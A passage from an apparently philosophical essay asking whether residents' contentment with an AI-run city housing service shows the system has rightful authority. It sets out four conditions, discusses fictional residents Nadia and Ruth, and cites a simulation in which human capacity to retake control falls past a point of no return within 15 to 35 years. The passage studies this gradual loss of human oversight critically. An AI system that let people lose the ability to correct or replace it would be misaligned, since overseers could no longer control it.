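| and safe dissent | 90% | 30% | 75% |

The step sizes are invented, and real ones would depend on the order of the steps. Someone who learns about human-run housing but sees no way to bring it back may go straight from ignorance to resignation and remain content throughout.

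*Knowledge of the alternative* has to include the alternative's faults and come from a source other than the system itself. The Beijing students with free access to foreign news mostly did not read it, so a public archive would not meet this condition by itself. People need to have spent some time looking at another arrangement, and preferably living with it.

*A usable way back* could mean that a resident can move to a city run by people, or that the residents together can restore human control where they are. Being able to move makes an individual's decision to stay more informative, but an observer who relies on that decision must also count the people who left. If 700 of 1,000 residents left a badly run city and the other 300 were satisfied, a survey of those who remained would show that everybody was content. Moving away also doesn't help people who want to stay in their own city and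 govern it, so rightful authority over the residents as a whole seems to require that they can restore human control there as well.

People's views count as *formed independently of the institution* if those people have teachers, newspapers and older relatives whose opinions do not depend on it, and if they still approve of it after hearing an honest account of how they came to approve. The phrase cannot require views that the institution never influenced, since there are none.

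*Safe dissent* means that residents can object without risking their flat or benefits. Otherwise they may consent in public while complaining in private, as James C. Scott found among subordinate groups.

The same four conditions matter if we think of acceptance as a kind of consent instead of as evidence. A person cannot give up a complaint she doesn't know she has, and her declining to press one means little when pressing it could achieve nothing. But even if a generation met all four conditions and approved, its approval would support only the second and third claims. The founders could have been either lucky or wise, and they would have to examine their own reasons to find out which.

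### Which conditions the city meets

The city comes closest to making dissent safe. Some residents who are waiting for a flat may keep quiet, but nobody punishes criticism, so fear is unlikely to explain much of the contentment there.

Nadia's contentment is poorly informed, since she has no particular reason to find out how other cities run their housing or how hers once did. Her views are also only partly independent. Her parents, friends and school influenced them, but whenever councillors discuss changing the rules, the only forecast of the effects comes from the system that would have to be changed.

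The city fails most clearly on reversibility. The statute lets the council take control again, but nobody has the skill to do it. In the simulation in *Policy myopia*, human capacity falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 if institutions adopt safeguards such as registers for contesting decisions. These figures depend on untested assumptions. If they were roughly right for the city, though, the council would have lost the ability to retake control before Nadia was old enough to vote, and possibly before she was born.

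Ruth does better than Nadia on two of the conditions. She knew the old council well, and she formed her ideas about it before the system existed. If she had approved of the handover in year two, when officers could still have taken the work back, her approval would have met all four conditions. The same approval in year fifteen counts for less, because by then she had no alternative. A city that wants its residents' approval to mean something should ask for it early and record the answers.

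When the conditions fail, Nadia's contentment is very weak evidence for or against the system. This doesn't show that the system lacks authority over her or that its rules are bad. Anyone who wants to defend or criticise it has to look at how it treats people and whether they could change it.

### Whether any society has met them

One could object that these conditions are too strict. Upbringing shaped the founders' preferences too, and Ruth's parents, who had never lived without an elected council, could not have replaced it with something entirely different. If Nadia's contentment counts for little, theirs should too, and perhaps no population's acceptance of its government has ever counted.

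Their contentment was never strong evidence that elected councils were best. Anyone who thinks those councils had rightful authority must rely on something more, such as the residents' ability to vote the councillors out.

Each condition in the table above makes contentment somewhat more informative when a society meets it, but the objection treats the conditions as a test that a society passes or fails. Ruth's parents could remove the council's leaders every few years, and sometimes did. They could compare their town with others that did things differently, and the newspaper that reported on the housing office got some of its figures elsewhere. These checks were imperfect, but Ruth's parents were more likely to stop accepting the council if it governed badly than Nadia is to stop accepting the system if it governs badly.

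The conditions do not favour human institutions as such, either. Hereditary monarchies with a loyal church and no free press met hardly any of them. An AI-run housing service would meet more if it published its rules in a form residents could follow, kept a human-run district for comparison and paid for officers who could take over within a month. Its residents' contentment would then deserve more weight than that of the monarchies' subjects.
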